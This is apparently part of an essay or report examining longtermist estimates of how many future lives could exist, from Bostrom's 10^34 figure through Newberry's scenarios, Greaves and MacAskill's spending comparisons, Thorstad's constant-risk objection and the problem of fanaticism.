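Bostrom thinks that 10^35 lives greatly underestimates what is possible. Settlers could take apart uninhabitable planets and use the material to build Earth-like ones, or live more densely, and he expects these changes to add at least a couple of orders of magnitude. They could also live in space instead of on planets, on the inner surface of huge hollow cylinders that spin to imitate gravity, as the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s. Counting these cylinders, Bostrom raises the total to perhaps 10^43 human lives, or 10^45 life-years.

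He does not show how he gets this number, but it passes a rough check. Spread over 10^20 stars and a billion years, it comes to 10^16 people around each star at any time, more than a million times the present population of Earth. The Stanford torus, a spinning habitat from a 1975 NASA design study, would have needed about 10 million tonnes of material for 10,000 people. At that rate, habitats for 10^16 people would need about a seventh of the mass of the Moon. That population is also well below the limit Newberry derives from the Sun's energy output. If people live in habitats like these, the estimate does not depend on the number of habitable planets per star.

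## How Ord and others used, enlarged or discounted the estimate

In the introduction to *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, Ord writes that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of generations. If humanity spread into space, he adds, it could have trillions of years and billions of worlds. He does not multiply these numbers into a total there. With Bostrom's assumption of a billion people per world, a billion worlds settled for a trillion years would give 10^30 life-years.

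Bostrom's calculation includes both duration and scale, as the years each planet lasts and the number of planets. Ord also cares about quality. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, an interview on the website Edge, he speaks of the heights each life could reach and what people might achieve. A count of life-years leaves this out, because a wretched year adds as much to the total as a wonderful one.

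Galaxies move out of reach every year, but Ord doesn't think this is a reason to hurry, because the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. On Bostrom's figure, each year of delay would still lose 2 × 10^24 life-years. But cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for 50 million years of delay, which supports Bostrom's 2003 conclusion that safety matters more than speed.

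### From possible lives to expected lives

Newberry objects that Bostrom's totals are for how many people could exist, while people making decisions need to know how many to expect. The report therefore gives size estimates for several possible futures, which readers can weight by probability.

On Earth, 11 billion lives per century for a million years come to about 10^14. For the Solar System, Newberry assumes that energy limits the population. The Sun emits about two billion times the power that reaches the Earth, so it could support about 20 quintillion people (2 × 10^19). Over 2.5 billion years, that gives roughly 10^27 lives. Newberry estimates 10^36 lives for a settled Milky Way and 10^45 for the reachable universe. The last estimate uses Ord's figure of 20 billion galaxies as the upper limit.

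The last two totals seem to contain an error. Newberry describes multiplying the Solar System's 20 quintillion people by the number of stars in the Milky Way (at least 100 billion). The result should be 2 × 10^30 people, but the report has 10^25. Correcting this would raise the total for the reachable universe from 10^45 to about 10^50.

Even Newberry's published estimate of 10^45 lives, or 10^47 life-years, is about three trillion times Bostrom's unrounded 3 × 10^34. Most of the difference comes from the number of people per star. Newberry's figures imply 10^14, while Bostrom's imply 10^6. Newberry also assumes about 13 times as many stars and a population that lasts 2,500 times as long.

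After weighting the scenarios, Newberry expects about 10^30 future lives, including digital ones. At 100 years per life, that is 10^32 life-years, a hundredth of what Bostrom thought possible for biological humans alone. A one in 10^15 chance of the scenario with 10^45 lives would be enough to produce Newberry's estimate.

(Newberry also gives an example of a sceptical reader who rules out settling the galaxy and allows only a one in 10,000 chance of filling the Solar System. The report puts this reader's expected total at 10^28 lives, but the printed inputs multiply out to about 10^23.)

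### What the expected numbers imply for spending

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill use Newberry's scenarios to argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The figures below are from the 2021 version.

Greaves and MacAskill point out that the largest scenario usually dominates an expected total. A 0.01 per cent chance of 10^36 biological lives in the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, regardless of the smaller scenarios. They still use only 10^24 as their main estimate, because higher numbers would make little difference to their argument. They also sympathise with the worry that an estimate of this size rests entirely on tiny chances of speculative futures. They therefore repeat each calculation with 10^18 lives,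 equivalent to a one in a billion chance of filling the Solar System, and with 10^14, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth.

Detecting the remaining large asteroids is their clearest example. The chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. They assume that an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. Detecting these asteroids would then lower the risk of extinction by about 3 × 10^-12, at a cost of at most $1.2 billion. The table gives the expected lives gained per $100.

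| Use of $100 | If 10^24 future lives are expected | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets, near-term lives only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With 10^14 expected lives, only spending on AI beats malaria nets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI estimate. With 10^18, all three kinds of spending beat the nets. The argument therefore needs far fewer lives than the 10^32 in Bostrom's settled universe, but it seems to need more than Greaves and MacAskill's figure for an Earth-bound future.

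Possible and expected totals are easy to confuse because the same numbers are used for both. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call 10^16 a typical lower-end estimate of expected future lives, whereas Bostrom's 10^16 was the number of lives the Earth has room for. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper converts a possible total into an expected one by multiplying a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years by ten billion lives per century, which gives 10^14 expected lives. An expected total of 10^16 would require a 10 per cent chance of that future.

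### A small risk in every century

Bostrom's modest sum treats a catastrophe avoided as if it secured all 10^16 lives on Earth. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that humanity would also have to survive every later century. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a model that he credits to Ord. Each century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r, so the expected value of the future is:

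V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity can expect about 100 more centuries. A billion people live 10^11 life-years in a century, so the expected future contains about 10^13 life-years, 100,000 times fewer than the 10^18 in Bostrom's estimate for Earth. The 10^-8 reduction in risk he considers, if it applies only to this century, is worth about 1,000 lives instead of a hundred million.

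This risk reduces the 10^34 figure far more. Light travels only 10,000 light-years in 100 centuries, a tenth of the way across the Milky Way. The chance of surviving a billion years at this risk is about one in 10^43,600, so the settled universe contributes essentially nothing.

In this model, removing all of the present century's risk is worth one extra century, however large the risk is. Halving a 20 per cent risk is worth no more than halving a 2 per cent risk, because a more dangerous world also has less future to save. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, similarly concludes that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to invest in avoiding it.

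Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are more valuable, as they would be if humanity spread through space. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about five million times the value of the present century when the risk is 0.02 per cent per century, but less than five times when it is 20 per cent.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the objection to a published biosecurity estimate that assumed 10^16 future life-years were at stake. In one version of that estimate, saving a life-year cost $31 to $1,600. Thorstad gets $60,000 to $3.1 million when he assumes a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century and a programme that lowers biological risk only in the present century. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year.

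### Whether the risk stays high

The most direct reply is that the risk will fall permanently. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for five centuries and one in ten million per century after that, humanity has a 33 per cent chance of surviving those five centuries, and the expected total on Earth over the next billion years is about 2 × 10^17 life-years. If the later risk falls only to 0.1 per cent per century, the expected total is about 3 × 10^13. The expected total therefore stays very large only if the later risk is extremely low.

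Ord puts this century's existential risk at one in six. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he says that a period this dangerous can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either lower the risk or succumb to it. That is a good reason to think the period will end, but it doesn't show which of the two will happen. Thorstad accepts that permanent safety would restore the high value of preventing extinction, but argues that the evidence that humanity will achieve it is weak. He also doubts that institutions founded now to reduce risk will still exist, or have successors, millions of years from now.

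Uncertainty about the risk helps Bostrom's case more than Thorstad's simple model suggests. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 1 per cent per century, but sees a 1 per cent chance that it will soon fall almost to zero. That second possibility alone adds 10^16 life-years on Earth, a thousand times the 10^13 from the constant-risk model. Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that a 50 per cent chance of no future only halves the expected total, while a small chance of a very large future can multiply it many times. A critic can therefore reject the large totals only by being nearly certain that lasting safety will never come.

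Space settlement might bring that safety. If ten settlements each had an independent 1 per cent chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be 10^-20, and survivors could resettle the empty ones. Newberry notes that almost all known natural catastrophes affect only one planet. But a war or a hostile AI could spread between settlements, so their risks would not be fully independent. Humanity would also have to survive present dangers until the settlements could manage without Earth.

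Falling birth rates could keep the future population small even without a catastrophe. Thorstad cites projections by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. In that case, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Groups with large families might reverse the decline, but Thorstad replies that their descendants may not have large families themselves, and that fertility has fallen even as technology has made raising children easier. These projections are a serious reason to doubt that people will fill every planet they could live on. They deserve much less confidence as a forecast for the next million years, since a lasting recovery in fertility at any point would overturn them.

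### How long the effects of an action last

Greaves and MacAskill also consider what they call the washing-out hypothesis, that the effects of present actions might fade so quickly that the near-term effects matter most. They reply that extinction is permanent and that survival may last a very long time, so the effects of tipping humanity towards survival need not fade.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney tested this idea with a model that Thorstad describes. One option costs a million dollars and provides 10,000 years of healthy life now. The other costs the same and slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. After that, humanity settles stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The expected value of the second option is:

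E = p ∫ (v_e + v_s n(st)) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, v_e is the value that life produces each year on Earth, v_s is the value it produces each year around one settled star, and n(st) is the number of stars that settlers moving at speed s have reached by time t. The last term reduces the value of later years because each year carries a risk r of an event, such as a later extinction, that eliminates the benefit. The integral runs until the universe can no longer support life.

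The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, but the exponential term eventually shrinks faster than that number grows. Tarsney finds that the second option is better if r is below 0.0135 per cent per year, or about 1.3 per cent per century. At that rate, about 95 per cent of its value comes from the first 60,000 years, when the settlers are still within 6,000 light-years of Earth. So the option can be better even if no one leaves the Milky Way, and the rest of the reachable universe adds little to its value.

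Thorstad thinks the settlers would move much more slowly. If each colony takes a thousand years to grow before it sends people to the next star, five light-years away, the frontier advances at only 0.5 per cent of light speed. The risk then has to be below about 0.15 per cent per century. Both thresholds are well below the 15 to 20 per cent that many longtermists give for this century, but the model's result depends on the risk after the first thousand years.

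### Whether extinction is a special case

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), Alexandrie and Eden accept that the future may be enormous but ask whether extinction is the only way to lose most of it. A version of the paper appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025.

They compare disasters by dividing the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction scores exactly 1, since it removes 100 per cent of both. A disaster that kills 10 per cent of people and reduces the whole future by 2 per cent scores 0.2. If the population never makes up the loss, the score is 1, and preventing that disaster is as cost-effective as preventing extinction. (The comparison assumes that governments already spend their prevention budgets where they save the most present lives.)

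Whether the population recovers from a disaster depends on why people have children. If natural resources limit the population, as in the economist Thomas Malthus's model, each survivor has more resources and the population grows back. If social norms set family size, the population may stay smaller permanently. A disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion leaves wages and wealth per person unchanged, so in standard economic models the survivors have no new reason to have more children.

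Parfit's comparison reverses if humanity never recovers. A war that killed 99 per cent of people would then also remove 99 per cent of the future, reducing 10^34 possible life-years to 10^32, and the step from peace to that war would be far worse than the further step to extinction.

Bostrom's estimate fits the Malthusian model better because it assumes a fixed number of people on every habitable planet. The survivors of a war could then eventually refill the Earth and settle the same planets, so extinction would again be the far greater loss. But Alexandrie and Eden point out that in the Malthusian model, a permanent increase in natural resources also permanently raises the population. Preventing extinction would then have to compete with ways of adding or protecting resources.

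### When tiny chances decide everything

A supporter of the 10^34 figure can concede much to these objections. Even if the chance that humans settle the universe is only one in 10^10, the expected total is still 10^24 life-years, or 10^22 lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by 10^-8 would then save 10^14 expected lives.

The same reasoning can lead to choices that look absurd. Suppose one project would certainly save a million people, while another has a one in 10^25 chance of securing a future of 10^32 lives. The second has an expected value of ten million lives, so by this reasoning it is the better choice, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Bostrom leaves the problem open in a footnote, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

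Fanaticism also makes the 10^34 figure itself matter less. Bostrom estimates 10^54 life-years for computer minds, so a one in 10^20 chance of that future is worth as much as a certainty of the biological one. Someone who multiplies value by probability, however small the probability, has little reason to care how many planets people could live on, because a larger and less likely future will always outweigh the biological one.

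One response is to ignore any chance below some threshold, but there is no obvious place to set it. A threshold of one in a billion would exclude the asteroid survey, which has about a 3 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, but not a one in a million chance of a settled universe, which gives 10^28 expected life-years. The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to the chance that such a future comes about or to the chance that one particular action secures it, which is usually far smaller.
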